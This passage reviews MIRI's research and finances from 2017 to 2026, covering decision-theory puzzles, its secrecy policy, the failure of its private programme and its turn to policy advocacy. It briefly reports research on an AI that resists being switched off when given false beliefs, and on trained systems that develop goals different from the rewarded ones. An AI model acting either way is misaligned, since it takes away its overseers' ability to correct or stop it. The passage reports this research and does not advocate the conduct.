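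The program's deductions are all valid. The problem is in working out what would happen if it took the other option. Once the program can prove that it will take the $5, taking the $10 is logically impossible, and anything follows from an impossibility. Probabilities have a similar problem. The chance of getting $10 given that the program takes the $10 is the probability that both happen divided by the probability that it takes the $10. If the program assigns zero probability to taking the $10, this is zero divided by zero.

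Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" by making $10 the default and $5 the action that follows a proof. If the program instead acted on whichever proof about its options it found first, its choice would depend on the order in which it searched. People easily take the $10, so there is presumably a sound way to reason about the options one rejects, and the problem is to state it precisely enough for a machine that can predict itself.

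### Publications from 2017 to 2019

MIRI's 2017 paper "Functional Decision Theory" proposes that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs, including inside a predictor's model of the agent. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent gives up the small sum and gets the large one. But the theory needs an account of what would happen if the procedure gave a different output, and the $5 and $10 example shows that this is hard to provide.

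Earlier work had suggested that an AI that was uncertain about what people want would let them switch it off. Ryan Carey's "Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework" showed that this can fail if the programmers' mistakes give the AI false beliefs about people. Garrabrant's "Goodhart Taxonomy" distinguished four ways a measure stops tracking what people care about once somebody tries hard to maximise it. It was among the winners of the first AI Alignment Prize and became a paper in 2018.

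Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, applied the methods behind logical induction to ordinary prediction problems unrelated to logic. Logical induction was developed partly because somebody could push a conventional reasoner's beliefs up and down indefinitely by choosing which theorems to show it. In 2017, the year MIRI hired him, Eisenstat constructed a conventional Bayesian reasoner that is immune to this, which made logical induction look slightly less necessary.

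"Risks from Learned Optimization" was the 2019 paper most clearly relevant to deep learning. It argues that training can produce a system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal may differ from the one the training rewarded. The usual comparison is with evolution, which selected people for having descendants, yet people use birth control. The paper came out of the work on subsystem alignment, so agent foundations was not as remote from deep learning as its critics thought. MIRI can take only part of the credit, because of the five authors, Garrabrant was on the staff, Evan Hubinger had been an intern and the other three were outside collaborators.

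Andrew Critch, BERI's founder, also published a paper in 2019 proving a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. MIRI announced the paper in its *December 2020 Newsletter*. The theorem leads a program to the wrong choice in the $5 and $10 case, but Critch used it to show how programs that can read each other's code could reliably cooperate.

MIRI also scored its own public research each year, from 1 (limited progress) to 5 (sizable progress). The scores below come from its review of 2017 and its *2018 in Review* (2019).

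| Research line | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 |

The fall in scores in 2017 supports the individual donor's view that it was a weaker year than 2016. The 2018 scores are harder to interpret because MIRI kept more of its work private than Garrabrant expected when he made that year's predictions. MIRI called the published results "interesting (though not groundbreaking)" and cautioned against using them to judge its overall progress.

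### Where the extra money went

MIRI spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, nearly $1 million more than it had planned. MIRI said the largest share of what it called the "bonus" support from 2017 went to recruiting, including eight workshops to introduce programmers to AI risk and about $170,000 for nine interns. It also spent about $300,000 on securing, renovating and fitting out a new office in Berkeley, and raised some salaries that were well below market rates. BERI's second grant was part of the bonus support, so it is more likely to have helped with costs like these than to have kept an existing researcher employed.

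MIRI eventually came close to its target of adding around ten research staff. It added three in 2018, and by December 2019 it had added eight in two years, with a ninth due in February, according to MIRI (2019).

### The unpublished research

Many of the new staff joined a private research programme. It grew out of ideas from Benya Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) describes only its broad aims. One was to find an entirely new basis for building powerful AI. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, gradually adjusting millions of numbers to improve the results, and MIRI thought the resulting systems were too opaque to align. It wanted methods that were as widely applicable but understandable from the start. Its staff tested their intuitions by writing code, much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians.

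Soares, who signed the update, called the purpose "deconfusion", meaning being able to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He gave the example of infinity. At ten he was puzzled that infinity plus 8 is still infinity, which had also puzzled good mathematicians in 1700, but by 20 he could use the clearer concepts that later mathematicians had worked out. By this standard it did not matter that machine learning researchers had no use for logical induction, because it had shown that probabilities could be sensibly assigned to mathematical claims.

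MIRI had been withholding more of its results since early 2017, before either BERI grant. In 2018 it adopted a policy of keeping results internal unless someone decided to release them. Its main fear was that ideas about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Some ideas would be harmless, and Soares gave the example of interval arithmetic, which keeps track of rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster. Others might be more like probability theory, which was central to the discovery of programs that recognise cats in photographs, although it can't do this by itself. MIRI thought it could take years to find out which kind an idea was.

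Another reason was that researchers who expected to publish found themselves avoiding lines of thought that might turn out to be dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. MIRI also said that writing for outsiders took time and that few of them seemed to get much from its half-finished ideas.

The policy made it hard for donors to judge MIRI's work, which the individual donor had already worried about in 2017. MIRI acknowledged this drawback, along with harder recruitment and less useful criticism from other scientists, and expected to face most of these problems in full. But it argued that the research would go significantly faster, and that the policy was now feasible because money was less of a constraint. The 2017 gifts, including BERI's, had helped ease that constraint.

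This answer will mainly satisfy people who already trust MIRI. Secrecy may speed up good research, but it also hides bad research from anyone who might notice the mistakes, and a donor cannot tell from outside which is happening. MIRI asked donors to rely on its record, particularly logical induction, and on its own excitement. "None of us expect this research to die soon," Soares wrote in November 2018.

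### The research fails

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares reported that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He was not sure whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. They had also been moving too slowly, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Some staff left, some tried to rescue parts of the work, and others looked for new ideas.

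MIRI deserves credit for announcing this plainly when outsiders had no way of finding out. But outsiders still could not see what MIRI had tried, so they could not help decide between Soares's three explanations or avoid repeating the mistake.

The failure was limited to part of MIRI's work. Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, a way of describing agents without assuming a fixed boundary between them and their surroundings. Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner is considering. Both continued the research MIRI was pursuing in 2017.

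MIRI was not short of money either. In 2020, it spent over $7.4 million, more than three times what it spent in 2017, and received $903,000 from SFF. SFF's absence from MIRI's November 2021 contributor list must therefore be due to how MIRI compiled the list.

### From mathematics to politics

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, the new chief executive, announced a change of strategy that had begun the previous year. MIRI now thought it very unlikely that alignment research would succeed in time to prevent human extinction. But the release of ChatGPT had made people, including policymakers, much more willing to discuss the danger. MIRI would therefore promote an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people, and explain its views to a broad audience. It would continue some research as a lower priority.

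This nearly reversed MIRI's position in 2018, when it told supporters that its comparative advantage was in research, not outreach. Many readers on the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the change. One critic expected MIRI to gain little political influence and to discourage people from technical work that might have solved the problem. Another reader asked how posts on internet forums would persuade decision-makers, when peer-reviewed papers carried more weight. Somebody replied that academic publishing was far too slow, but this is a weak excuse because MIRI had held these views for many years.

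The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI wrote in a newsletter that the team was "parting ways" with it so that Garrabrant and others could continue as independent researchers. But Demski, one of the 2017 hires, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team, and that he had spent much of the first half of the year dealing with the decision.

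### MIRI in 2025 and 2026

MIRI's main project in 2025 was a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. It reached number seven on the New York Times nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) reported that several members of Congress had said the book influenced their thinking, but said it was too early to be confident about its effect. A separate governance team drafted an international agreement to stop the race to superintelligence and studied how governments might check how others were using their AI chips. Donors can read this work, unlike MIRI's research from 2018.

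MIRI spent about $7.1 million in 2025 and expected to spend around $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million on outreach and $2.3 million on research. The research figure included most of the governance work, so mathematics and other alignment work would get only part of it. MIRI then received far more than it had planned for. Its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $3.4 million from the fundraiser, $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz and $2.9 million from an anonymous donor, which together roughly tripled its reserves.

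In 2026 MIRI started AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel, and wrote memos for policymakers. One memo covered an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in geometry. Another, which MIRI updated in October, collected evidence that China was willing to cooperate on governing AI. Soares, now MIRI's president, was still calling for limits on advanced AI that month. Tech Times' *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reports that he had paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years because he thought AI might cause human extinction within a decade.

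MIRI continues a little of its older research. In late 2025 it still supported what it called "a small amount" of technical alignment work, and its team page in spring 2026 listed Eisenstat and Fallenstein under research.
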